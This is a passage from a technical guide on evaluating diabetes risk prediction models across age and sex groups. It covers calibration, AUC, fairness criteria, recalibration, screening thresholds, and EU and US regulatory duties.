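Setting aside a random fifth of the data also leaves most cases out of the test. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer fits the model five times, each time on a different four-fifths of the cohort, and tests it on the remaining fifth. All 40 younger cases then contribute to the test, although they still come from the same source as the training data.

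Splitting groups by both age and sex leaves even fewer cases. If half of the 8 younger cases are men and the model finds 3 of those 4, the interval for the share it finds runs from 30% to 95%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a dataset with 32 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, 8 of which had fewer than ten people. The paper proposes a regression that estimates performance in all the groups together, so that estimates for small groups also use data from larger ones. For young men, this would mean relying partly on results from young women and older men. If young men differ from both, the estimate will be misleading, as a shared weight in the risk model would be.

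Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model works equally well in six age and sex groups, and the developer tests each at the usual 5% level, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will appear to differ. The developer can limit this by choosing the groups in advance and looking for the same pattern in a second dataset.

### Why AUC falls inside age groups

The crude model, which uses only age group, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.67 in the whole invented cohort and 0.5 within every age group. The AUC is calculated from pairs of a case and a non-case. In 62% of these pairs, the two people come from different age groups, and the case is the older one in 77% of those. Testing each age group separately leaves only pairs from the same age group, which the model cannot rank.

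Models with more predictors lose discrimination for the same reason. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs*, a study of high blood pressure in Chile, reports an AUC of 0.890 overall but 0.742 to 0.760 within three age bands. The study describes the drop as the expected result of restricting age, not a sign that the model is invalid. The AUC in any one band should therefore be compared with the AUC in other bands, not with the overall figure.

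Comparing AUCs between age bands can also mislead, because the AUC depends on how much people's true risks vary. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve among both cases and non-cases, with a standard deviation of 1.2 among younger adults and 0.7 among older ones. Even if every predicted risk is correct, the AUC will be 0.80 in the younger group and 0.69 in the older one. Older people's risks may vary less because most already have several risk factors and incidence changes little with age after 60.

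*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* offers two benchmarks that help separate differences between groups of people from faults in the model. One is the model-based c-statistic, the AUC expected in a group if all the predicted risks were correct. The other is the AUC after refitting the model's weights in that group. If a model's AUC in older people is 0.69 and its model-based c-statistic is also 0.69, it ranks them as well as its predictors allow. If the model-based c-statistic is 0.78, the model's weights are probably wrong for older people.

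The calibration slope gives similar information, and it can show that a lower AUC in older people has more than one cause. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested CHARGE-AF, a score that predicts the heart rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, on American medical records covering 4.75 million people. The concordance index (another version of the AUC) fell from 0.72 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.57 at ages 85 to 90, and the calibration slope fell from 1.22 to 0.42. A narrower range of true risks would not change the slope, so the score must also have exaggerated the differences in risk among the oldest people. The records did not include dates of death, which may partly explain the poor results at those ages.

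### The NHANES-to-BRFSS study

Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested a diabetes model by age and sex in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*. They trained an XGBoost model on 15,685 adults from NHANES surveys between 2015 and 2020 and tested it on 1,285,783 people from the BRFSS telephone surveys of 2020 to 2022. The model used eight predictors that need no blood test: age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, smoking, physical activity, past heart attack and past stroke. In NHANES, a case was anyone with a blood test result in the diabetic range, a reported diagnosis or diabetes medication. In BRFSS, it was anyone who reported a diagnosis.

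XGBoost had an AUC of 0.794 in cross-validation on NHANES and 0.717 in BRFSS. Logistic regression did almost as well in NHANES, with an AUC of 0.776. The table shows the BRFSS results by group.

| Group | People | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–39 | 285,445 | 0.742 | 0.738–0.746 |
| Age 40–59 | 512,338 | 0.728 | 0.725–0.731 |
| Age 60 and over | 488,000 | 0.607 | 0.604–0.610 |
| Men | 595,462 | 0.723 | 0.721–0.725 |
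| Women | 687,435 | 0.712 | 0.710–0.714 |
| Normal weight | 287,445 | 0.735 | 0.731–0.739 |
| Overweight | 445,231 | 0.718 | 0.715–0.721 |
| Obesity | 553,107 | 0.698 | 0.695–0.701 |

Pall and colleagues describe the 0.135 gap in AUC between the youngest and oldest groups as severe bias. They argue that the people most likely to have diabetes receive the worst predictions, and that using the model would worsen health inequality. The gap is far too large to be chance. But they do not report calibration by age, so it is unclear whether the predicted risks are less accurate for older people than for younger people.

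A narrower range of risks among the oldest adults probably explains much of the gap. If the model's weights were correct and its scores followed a bell curve, an AUC of 0.742 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.92 among the younger adults' scores, and an AUC of 0.607 would imply about 0.38 among the oldest. Some narrowing is expected, but 0.38 is very small. Body mass index alone would give about 0.5, using the weight of 0.08 per point in the invented detection rule and the spread Pall and colleagues report for BRFSS as a whole. Part of the gap may therefore come from weights that fit older people badly. Calculating the model-based c-statistic for each age group would help settle the question.

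BRFSS relies on self-reported diagnoses, so it counts people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy, although the model rightly gives many of them high risks. In the survey that Gwira and colleagues analysed, 20.5% of people aged 60 and over had diagnosed diabetes and 6.8% had undiagnosed diabetes, so about 8.6% of those without a diagnosis had the disease. If undiagnosed people's scores resemble those of diagnosed people, correcting the labels would raise the AUC from 0.607 to about 0.617 in the oldest group and by about 0.003 in the youngest. Missed diagnoses therefore explain roughly 0.01 of the 0.135 gap between the two groups.

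Reported diagnoses could also affect the AUC in ways that are harder to measure. Many older people have had diabetes for years and may have lost weight or become more active since their diagnosis, which would make them resemble people without the disease. The two surveys also seem to have measured physical activity differently, since 25.4% of NHANES participants counted as active, compared with 75.8% in BRFSS. Physical activity was the model's third most important predictor.

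For sex, Pall and colleagues report a p-value of 0.142 and conclude that there is no significant difference. But their intervals are narrow and do not overlap, and the gap of 0.011 between them implies a p-value far below 0.001. A p-value of 0.142 would require the standard error of the difference to be about five times as large as the intervals imply. The difference is therefore probably real, but too small to matter in practice. The body mass index categories are also inconsistent, because they leave out anyone below 18.5 yet add up to the whole sample.

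#### Overestimated risks and inconsistent figures

The model overestimated risk in BRFSS. Among the tenth of people with the highest predicted risk, all above 50%, only 40 to 45% had diabetes. Pall and colleagues suggest that the model learned patterns specific to NHANES, but they also gave cases extra weight in training, which by itself inflates predicted odds. Because 18.5% of the training cohort had diabetes, giving cases as much total weight as non-cases would multiply the odds by about 4.4, turning a true risk of 45% into a predicted 78%.

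The reported error is smaller. Pall and colleagues say that a prediction of 60% could correspond to an observed frequency of 45%, which would inflate the odds by a factor of about 1.8. The lower prevalence in BRFSS (13.3%) could by itself inflate them by a factor of about 1.5. Class weighting may have contributed, but its full effect does not appear in the published results.

The model's Brier score in BRFSS was 0.123, worse than the 0.115 it would have scored by assigning everyone the average risk of 13.3%. Pall and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model only when its Brier score exceeds 0.15, so under that rule their own model would not be recalibrated. A fixed limit is even less suitable for younger adults. If 2% of them have diabetes, predicting twice the right risk for everyone gives a Brier score of only 0.02.

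The internal results contain another inconsistency. In NHANES, the model correctly identified 76.2% of people with diabetes and 69.5% of people without it. Pall and colleagues also report that 43.8% of the people it flagged had diabetes and 90.1% of those it did not flag did not. Combined with the first two figures, each of these implies a prevalence of about 24%, not the stated 18.5%. At 18.5%, they would be about 36% and 93%. The BRFSS figures imply a prevalence of about 12%, closer to the stated 13.3%. The NHANES results may therefore come from a different set of people than the paper describes, or one of the figures may be wrong.

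Pall and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears. Van Calster and colleagues advise against this method because it treats missed cases and false alarms as equally important, which is rarely true in medicine. A screening service that would accept 19 false alarms to find one case should use a threshold of 5%, even if the Youden index is highest at a different threshold.

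### Age gaps in other validations

European data show that a model can rank people by risk better in one group than in another but be less well calibrated in that group. Kengne and colleagues first adjusted 12 models to the incidence of diabetes in each country, then compared people under 60 with those aged 60 and over. Discrimination was always better in the younger group. Four models predicted the number of cases acceptably in both groups, and the Cambridge model overestimated risk in both. Most of the others overestimated risk in the younger group and underestimated it in the older group, but two German models, KORA and Potsdam, did the opposite.

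Most of these models discriminated better among younger people, but many also overestimated their risk, which a developer who checked only discrimination would miss. Kengne and colleagues also point out that dividing people by a variable that predicts the disease is enough to lower discrimination. Their participants were about 54 years old on average, so the results for people under 60 mostly describe middle age and do not show how well the models work at 30.

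QDiabetes also ranked risk most accurately among people under 40 and least accurately among those aged 60 and over. In the American cohorts that Alva and colleagues studied, simple equations worked worst in the oldest group. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, reports a similar pattern, with an AUC of 0.95 at ages 18 to 49 and 0.85 at 80 and over, the group with the highest death rate.

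Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2024), in *Disparate Model Performance and Stability in Machine Learning Clinical Support*, compared younger and older groups of equal size. They took the youngest 40% and the oldest 40% of people in each of seven public datasets, two on diabetes and five on heart disease. They drew two samples from each of two large datasets, which gave nine test sets. The younger group had the higher AUC in seven of the nine, and the older group did in one heart disease dataset. In the three diabetes test sets, the AUCs for the younger and older groups were 0.69 and 0.65, 0.62 and 0.58, and 0.60 and 0.58.

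Bilionis and colleagues conclude that equal representation does not guarantee equal performance, and their results support this. The age comparisons need careful interpretation because the age limits differ between datasets. In the smaller diabetes dataset, the "young" group ended at 23 and the "old" group started at 33, while in the larger one, the "young" group extended to 65. The p-values are also too low because the tests count 66 models fitted to the same records as separate evidence.

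They also extended the learning curves to estimate how much more data the weaker group would need to reach the same AUC. For older people in the diabetes test sets, the estimated increase was 112% to 192%. In one heart dataset, they estimated that no amount of data would be enough. This is expected if older people differ less from one another in true risk, and it is a reason not to make equal AUC the goal of recruitment.

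Bilionis and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either sex. They summarise the models as slightly favouring men, but the AUC was significantly higher for men in three test sets and for women in another three.

The study also measured self-consistency, which is not among the five checks. It is the chance that two models trained on different samples of the same data will classify a person the same way. Predictions were significantly less stable for older people in four of the nine test sets, but stability did not differ significantly between men and women. Instability may partly reflect prevalence, since two models are more likely to disagree on how to classify a person whose risk is close to the threshold than one whose risk is 2%. At a threshold of 5%, the unstable predictions in a diabetes model could be those for younger adults with several risk factors.

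### One threshold at every age

Even when every predicted risk is correct, using a single threshold to decide whom to test finds a smaller share of the cases in a low-risk group than in a high-risk group. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in the invented cohort and has an AUC of 0.75 within each age group, again with bell-curve scores. The table shows the results if a clinic tests everyone whose predicted risk is 5% or more.

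| Age group | Cases | Cases found | Sensitivity | False alarms | Share of flagged people with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 139 | 8% |
| 40–59 | 400 | 358 | 90% | 2,233 | 14% |
| 60 and over | 800 | 786 | 98% | 2,804 | 22% |

The model misses 28 of the 40 younger cases because their predicted risk is below 5%. These predictions are correct, since fewer than one in 20 people with similar predictor values has diabetes.

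A gap in sensitivity between men and women can arise in the same way. Kartoun and colleagues applied a 5% cut-off to five-year risks of atrial fibrillation. Among people aged 65 to 74 in the American records, sensitivity was 31 percentage points lower for women than for men, and specificity was 33 points higher. They treat such gaps as a possible sign of unfairness, but a correct model would also produce a gap if women of that age really had a lower risk. Comparing observed with predicted cases in each sex would show whether the score underestimated women's risk.

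### Calibration against equal error rates

Researchers who study fairness often ask for equalised odds, which means that sensitivity and the false alarm rate must be the same in every group. When prevalence differs, this requirement usually conflicts with using one risk threshold for everyone. The reason follows from a simple formula:

odds of diabetes among flagged people = odds of diabetes in the group × (sensitivity / false alarm rate)

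If sensitivity and the false alarm rate are the same at every age, the last part of the formula is too. A flag would then indicate different odds of diabetes at different ages. In the invented cohort, the odds are 0.02 in the youngest group and 0.25 in the oldest, so flagged people in the oldest group would have about 12 times the odds of those flagged in the youngest.

To give every age group a sensitivity of 90%, the clinic in the example would need thresholds of 0.9% for younger adults, 4.9% for the middle group and 10.4% for people aged 60 and over. It would then find 36 of the 40 younger cases, but in total it would find 1,116 cases instead of 1,156, with about 5,500 false alarms instead of 5,200. Each additional younger case found would add about 46 false alarms, whereas using a 5% threshold means accepting at most 19 per additional case.

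Chohlas-Wood and colleagues make this argument with NHANES data. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, their model missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Equalizing the rates at 0.7% would require a threshold of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Clinics would then test White people who were unlikely to benefit and skip Asian people who were likely to. They argue against enforcing equal error rates because doing so can harm people in both groups.

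Pall and colleagues, by contrast, want future researchers to try training methods that impose equalised odds or demographic parity (flagging the same share of each group). They believe the present gaps would deepen health inequality. Under demographic parity, a clinic would have to test the same share of 25-year-olds as of 65-year-olds. A model that met either requirement with a single threshold would have to give inaccurate risks for at least some age groups.

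Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates arises even with the best possible model, so poor models and small datasets are not its cause. The best possible model gives each person the true risk for their combination of predictors. If it can use group membership, its risks are calibrated in every group, but its error rates generally differ between groups. The error rates are equal when cases look the same in every group, non-cases do too, and the model ignores group membership. A diabetes model that uses age does not meet these conditions.

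In one simulation study, adding group membership as a predictor improved overall fit and net benefit whenever group membership carried extra information. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, so a developer who looked at only one of them could have mistaken a better model for a worse one.

To examine performance gaps between groups, Pfohl and colleagues also suggest reweighting the whole test population to match one group, for example in its mix of predictors or predicted risks, and comparing the model's performance in the reweighted population with its performance in the group. If the gap disappears after matching on predicted risk, the difference in the spread of risks explains it. Using this method on BRFSS could show how much of the low AUC among older people comes from their narrower range of risks.

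A poor model can pass the comparison based on predicted risk. The crude model that uses only age group would pass because a 10% prediction means a 10% risk for everyone who receives it, yet it gives all younger adults the same prediction. AUC therefore still needs to be checked after calibration.

Those who argue for equal sensitivity have a legitimate concern that calibration does not address. Finding diabetes at 30 may be more valuable than finding it at 75, because a younger person has more years to develop complications. Van Calster and colleagues accept that the weight of each kind of error can vary with a patient's characteristics. If a clinic decided that finding one case in a younger adult justified 49 false alarms, its threshold for younger adults would be 2%. In the example, it would find 27 of the 40 cases, with about 620 false alarms. This would make the clinic's priorities explicit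 and leave the predicted risks correct.

The case for calibration also depends on accurate labels. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the data represent the target population and record outcomes without bias. If doctors have missed many of the younger people with diabetes, those missed diagnoses distort all five checks, so the checks are worth repeating for younger adults in a survey that gives every participant a blood test.

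## Correcting the model and documenting its limits

A test by age and sex can reveal several kinds of error, and each needs its own correction. The table lists these corrections in order, from the one that needs the fewest cases to those that need new data.

| What the test shows in a group | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks are too high or too low by a similar factor throughout | Wrong baseline risk | Reset the intercept for that group |
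| High risks are too high and low risks too low (slope below 1) | Weights too large | Reset the slope along with the intercept |
| Risks are too high at some ages and too low at others | Wrong shape with age | Refit with curves or age interactions |
| Calibration is good but ranking is poor | Predictors carry too little information | Measure something new, such as blood glucose |
| The intervals are too wide to tell | Too few cases | Recruit more people, or exclude the age range from use |

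Developers should check the labels before correcting anything, because resetting the intercept to match medical records also builds missed diagnoses into the model.

### An intercept correction for younger adults

The straight-line model predicted 66 cases among the 2,000 younger adults in the invented cohort, but there were 40. Suppose a version with more predictors but the same totals sorts these people into three levels of risk.

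| Younger adults | Risk before | Cases predicted before | Risk after | Cases predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1.5% | 21 | 0.9% | 12.5 |
| 500 | 6.0% | 30 | 3.6% | 18.1 |
| 100 | 15.0% | 15 | 9.4% | 9.4 |
| All 2,000 | 3.3% | 66 | 2.0% | 40 |

The developer makes the correction in three steps.

1. Convert each predicted risk to a score. A risk of 6% has a score of −2.75.
2. Find the one number that, added to every younger adult's score, makes the predicted risks add up to 40. Here it is −0.53.
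3. Convert the new scores back to risks. The score of −2.75 becomes −3.28, a risk of 3.6%.

Standard software finds the correction by fitting a logistic regression that keeps the old score fixed and changes only the intercept. The difference between the log odds of 2% and 3.3%, −0.51, is a good first guess. The correction multiplies every younger adult's odds by 0.59, so their ranking by risk doesn't change.

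With 40 cases, the 95% interval for the correction runs from −0.85 to −0.21, so the model clearly overestimates risk, but by an uncertain amount. With only 8 cases, as in a test set containing a fifth of the cohort, the interval would run from −1.24 to +0.18, so the developer could not be sure the model needed correcting.

Correcting by group also creates a jump at the boundary. The same model predicted 348 cases at ages 40 to 59 when there were 400, so that group needs a correction of about +0.15. An uncorrected risk of 5% would become 3.0% at age 39 and 5.8% at age 40. When neighbouring groups need corrections in opposite directions, the formula has the wrong shape, and refitting it with a curve for age is better than adding a separate constant for each group.

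### Slopes, predictors and exclusions

To correct the slope as well, the developer fits two numbers, a and b:

new score = a + b × old score

In the table above, the model's predicted odds for the 100 younger adults at highest risk are 11.6 times those for the 1,400 at lowest risk. Correcting the model with a slope of 0.78, the value expected after fitting ten weights to 40 cases, would reduce that ratio to 6.8. But a slope estimated from 40 cases has an interval of roughly plus or minus 0.3. A developer with so few younger cases would usually do better to estimate one slope from the whole cohort and reset only the intercept for younger adults.

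Neither correction changes how a model ranks people within a group. Better ranking requires more information about each person, which may help more at some ages than at others. In the American cohorts that Alva and colleagues studied, for example, blood tests added little at ages 18 to 30.

If there are too few younger cases to test the model, the developer can restrict it to people aged 40 and over. The software should then not give a risk score for anyone younger, since a warning in the manual is easy to miss. Younger adults would need another way to be selected for a blood test. The American Diabetes Association's criteria, being overweight and having one other risk factor, could be used for this without a model.

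### A recalibration in Africa and Europe

Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues tested five published models on 1,607 Ghanaians, 515 residents of Soweto and 3,044 Swedes, none of whom had dysglycaemia at the start. The table gives the ratio of predicted to observed cases, so 1 is ideal.

| Model | Ghanaians | Soweto | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Diabetes Risk Model | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Finnish (FINDRISK) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
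| French (DESIR) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Framingham, personal | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Framingham, clinical | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.78 |

Much of the underestimation occurs because earlier researchers built these models to find or predict diabetes, whereas dysglycaemia also includes prediabetes. Among the Swedes, 27.5% developed dysglycaemia over about ten years but only 6.2% developed diabetes. When Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues counted diabetes alone, the African, Finnish and personal Framingham models still underestimated risk by 6% to 74%.

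The calibration slopes were also too low, from 0.23 to 0.62, so the models exaggerated the differences in risk between people. The researchers therefore fitted a new intercept and slope for each model and cohort, and again for men and women separately. The ratios and slopes then moved close to 1. This was bound to happen, because they appear to have fitted and tested the corrections on the same people. The average gap between predicted and observed risk is more informative, and it fell to 2.3 percentage points or less among the Ghanaians and Swedes and to 3.4 or less in Soweto.

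Recalibration could not improve how well the models ranked people by risk, and every AUC for dysglycaemia stayed between 0.59 and 0.67. The clinical Framingham model still underestimated risk among people with low predicted risks, particularly in Soweto, and accuracy still differed between men and women. The gain in usefulness was also limited. In Soweto, where 35% of people developed dysglycaemia, the corrected models did better than offering prevention to everyone only at risk thresholds of about 30% and above. Among the Ghanaians, they did better from a threshold of about 10%.

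A developer should look for the cause of an error before correcting it, because a new intercept can hide a missing input. The clinical Framingham model overestimated risk by 78% in Sweden. Most Swedish records lacked HDL cholesterol, a predictor that lowers the estimated risk, and the researchers had left that predictor out. In the 664 Swedes who did have an HDL measurement, the model underestimated risk by 26%.

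The study supports recalibration for a new country or outcome, but provides little evidence about younger adults. Participants were on average 43 to 52 years old, and the main results are split by sex, not by age band.

### Age-specific thresholds

At a testing threshold of 5%, a clinic would give blood tests to 600 younger adults using the uncorrected model and 100 using the corrected one. If the corrected risks are right, correcting the model reduces the number of younger cases found from about 28 of 40 to about 9. Keeping the overestimate to find more cases would give patients false risks, and the amount of extra testing would depend on the size of an accidental error. The clinic should decide openly whether to use a lower threshold for younger adults.

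The argument for a single threshold is that people with the same chance of having diabetes should get the same offer of testing. A 30-year-old and a 65-year-old who each have a 5% risk are equally likely to benefit from a test, if benefit means only that it finds the disease. A single rule is also easy to explain.

The argument for age-specific thresholds is that finding a case early in life may prevent more harm. *Life expectancy associated with different ages at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in high-income countries* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2023) combined long-running studies of about 1.5 million people. At American death rates, 50-year-olds with diabetes died on average 14 years earlier than those without it if they were diagnosed at 30, 10 years earlier if diagnosed at 40, and 6 years earlier if diagnosed at 50.

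Complications can also appear quickly. In *Long-Term Complications in Youth-Onset Type 2 Diabetes* (2021), the TODAY Study Group followed 500 Americans who had developed type 2 diabetes in childhood or adolescence. By an average age of 26, about 13 years after diagnosis, 60% had damage to the kidneys, nerves or eyes. These patients are younger and probably sicker than most people a screening model would find, so the 60% figure is not an estimate for screened adults.

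A clinic can set its threshold to account for this difference in harm. At a 5% threshold, it accepts 19 needless tests per case found. If the value of finding a case is proportional to the years of life lost, a diagnosis at 30 is worth 14/6 times as much as one at 50. The clinic would then accept about 44 needless tests per case, and the threshold would fall to 1 in 45, or 2.2%. At that threshold, the corrected model would again send 600 younger adults for testing and find about 28 of the 40 cases.

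This calculation's weak point is that it treats years lost to a disease as years that screening would save. *Screening for type 2 diabetes and population mortality over 10 years* (Simmons, Echouffo-Tcheugui and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial of more than 20,000 high-risk people aged 40 to 69 in English general practices, in which screening did not reduce deaths within ten years. The trial didn't include younger adults or cover the longer period over which they might benefit, so it doesn't show whether screening would extend their lives, but it makes a precise figure such as 2.2% hard to defend.

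Repeated assessment also weakens the case for a lower threshold. People aged 30 whose risk is just below 5% can return in three years, so the few who have the disease go undetected for three years rather than a lifetime. This works only if the clinic invites people back.

Estimating lifetime risk is another way to give weight to younger people, because a ten-year model ignores a 30-year-old's risk after age 40. Gregg, Zhuo and colleagues (2014), in *Trends in lifetime risk and years of life lost due to diabetes in the USA*, estimated that about 40% of Americans aged 20 would be diagnosed with diabetes at some point. An average that high is a good reason to offer all young adults advice on diet and exercise. It is less useful for choosing whom to test now, because most people who will develop diabetes do not yet have it.

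The evidence supports a somewhat lower threshold for younger adults but does not establish an exact value. A clinic that adopts a lower threshold should first calibrate the risks, then state how many unnecessary tests it accepts per case found at each age. By the same reasoning, a clinic could raise the threshold for people in their eighties, who have less time to benefit.

### What to document on age and sex

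*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. It includes items on whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, and on reporting performance with confidence intervals in key subgroups. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for people judging someone else's model. It covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and whether the model suits the population in question.

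*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the STANDING Together recommendations. Under these recommendations, people who compile a dataset should describe who is in it, who is missing and how they recorded characteristics such as sex. People who use the dataset should identify groups at risk of harm and report how the model performs for those groups.

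For the invented cohort, a record that meets these aims might look like this.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Finding undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in adults aged 20 and over in general practice |
| People and cases by age | 2,000 and 40 at ages 20–39; 4,000 and 400 at 40–59; 4,000 and 800 from 60 |
| People and cases by age and sex together | The same counts, split into men and women |
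| Label | One HbA1c test; no antibody tests to identify type 1 |
| People excluded | Number with missing values in each age and sex group |
| Use of age and sex | Curve for age, term for sex, interaction of age with body mass index |
| Changes to the data or risks | No resampling; intercept for ages 20–39 lowered by 0.53, interval −0.85 to −0.21 |
| Performance | Observed and predicted cases, slope, AUC and sensitivity in each group, with intervals |
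| Thresholds | The value at each age and the number of needless tests it accepts per case |
| Known limits | Too few cases among young men to test the model for them |

When the data include teenagers, Muralidharan and colleagues ask developers to also record each patient's age at enrolment, developmental measures such as height and weight percentiles, and the ages of the people on whom the algorithm will be used. Their framework is a proposal and had not been through a formal consensus process when they published it.

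### What the law asks in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases likely to harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

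The article does not require equal numbers of each age or sex. It also lets developers meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so a cohort with too few younger adults could be acceptable when combined with a second one. For systems developed without training on data, the requirements apply only to the test data.

The wording leaves developers to decide how much is enough. Ceccon and colleagues criticise the rules on bias as vague and propose, as a proof of concept, a "data bias profile" that measures under-representation, label errors and predictors that reveal group membership. Official technical standards could eventually settle the question, since a system that follows them counts as compliant. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only the standard on quality management had appeared and the others were still in development.

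The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) places medical devices under the later date, so that date would apply to most diabetes risk software that needs outside certification. A tool used to decide who is eligible for a public health service might fall under Annex III instead.

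Models on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A developer who expects to refit an older model with new age terms should therefore ask a regulator in advance whether this counts as a significant change.

The regulation of medical devices may also change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) notes that a December 2025 Commission proposal would make the medical device rules the main framework for such products.

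Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out a new provision allowing developers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

In the United States, the main duty falls on hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The regulation reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* extends this ban to tools that support patient care. Organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, as almost every diabetes risk model does, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. These duties took effect in May 2025.

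The rule does not forbid the use of age. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, a January 2025 letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, states that age is more likely than race to have a clinical, evidence-based purpose and may not need extensive mitigation. The letter suggests asking vendors about input variables, auditing tools in real use, and testing whether a tool's output varies with characteristics such as age or sex. This last test is of little use for diabetes, because a correct model's output varies greatly with age. Comparing predicted and observed cases in each age group is a better check.

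A federal court struck down parts of the regulation in October 2025. According to the Federal Register (2026) notice, the decision concerns only the extension of sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on decision tools is not among the provisions the court listed, and the rest of the rule remains in force.

Hospitals may soon find it harder to get information about predictive tools from vendors. Developers of certified health software currently have to supply these details in an AI model card, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule from ONC, the federal health technology office, would remove that requirement. A hospital can protect itself by asking in the purchase contract for patient counts and model results by age and sex.

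### Watching the model in use

A model that is correct today will become less accurate as the disease changes. If diabetes among younger adults grew by 5.31% a year, the rate reported in SEARCH for type 2 diabetes in people under 20, it would be about 30% more common after five years. A model calibrated at the start would then predict only 77% of the cases.

One clinic could easily miss a rise of about 30%. Among 2,000 younger adults, it would see about 52 cases instead of 40, which chance could explain. A clinic needs roughly 120 observed cases to have a good chance of detecting the rise, so small clinics need to pool their results.

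Changes in screening can produce the same signal without a change in the disease. At US rates, doctors would have diagnosed about 26 of the 40 younger cases in the invented cohort. If a lower starting age for screening led them to find half of the other 14, recorded cases would rise by 27%, almost as much as in five years of real growth. A developer who raised the intercept in response would be correcting for better detection. Two checks can help separate the explanations. If screening explains the rise, newly screened patients should have lower HbA1c at diagnosis than patients who came in with symptoms, and a survey that tests everyone should show no rise in total prevalence.

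The model also influences the data that people later use to judge it. Article 10 specifically mentions this kind of feedback in its requirement to check for bias. If a clinic tests only the people the model flags, cases among the others go unrecorded and their low predictions appear correct. In the worked example, the corrected model with a 5% threshold leaves 1,900 younger adults untested, about 31 of them with diabetes. Testing a random 500 of them would be expected to find 8 cases, with an interval for the prevalence from 0.8% to 3.1%. This interval is wide, but repeating the sampling each year and pooling the results would narrow it.

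A model of future diabetes will seem to overestimate risk if people with high predicted risks join a weight-loss programme and some of them avoid the disease as a result. Lowering its predictions would then deny the programme to the next people who need it. The clinic should record who received help and, where possible, judge calibration among people with similar risks who did not.
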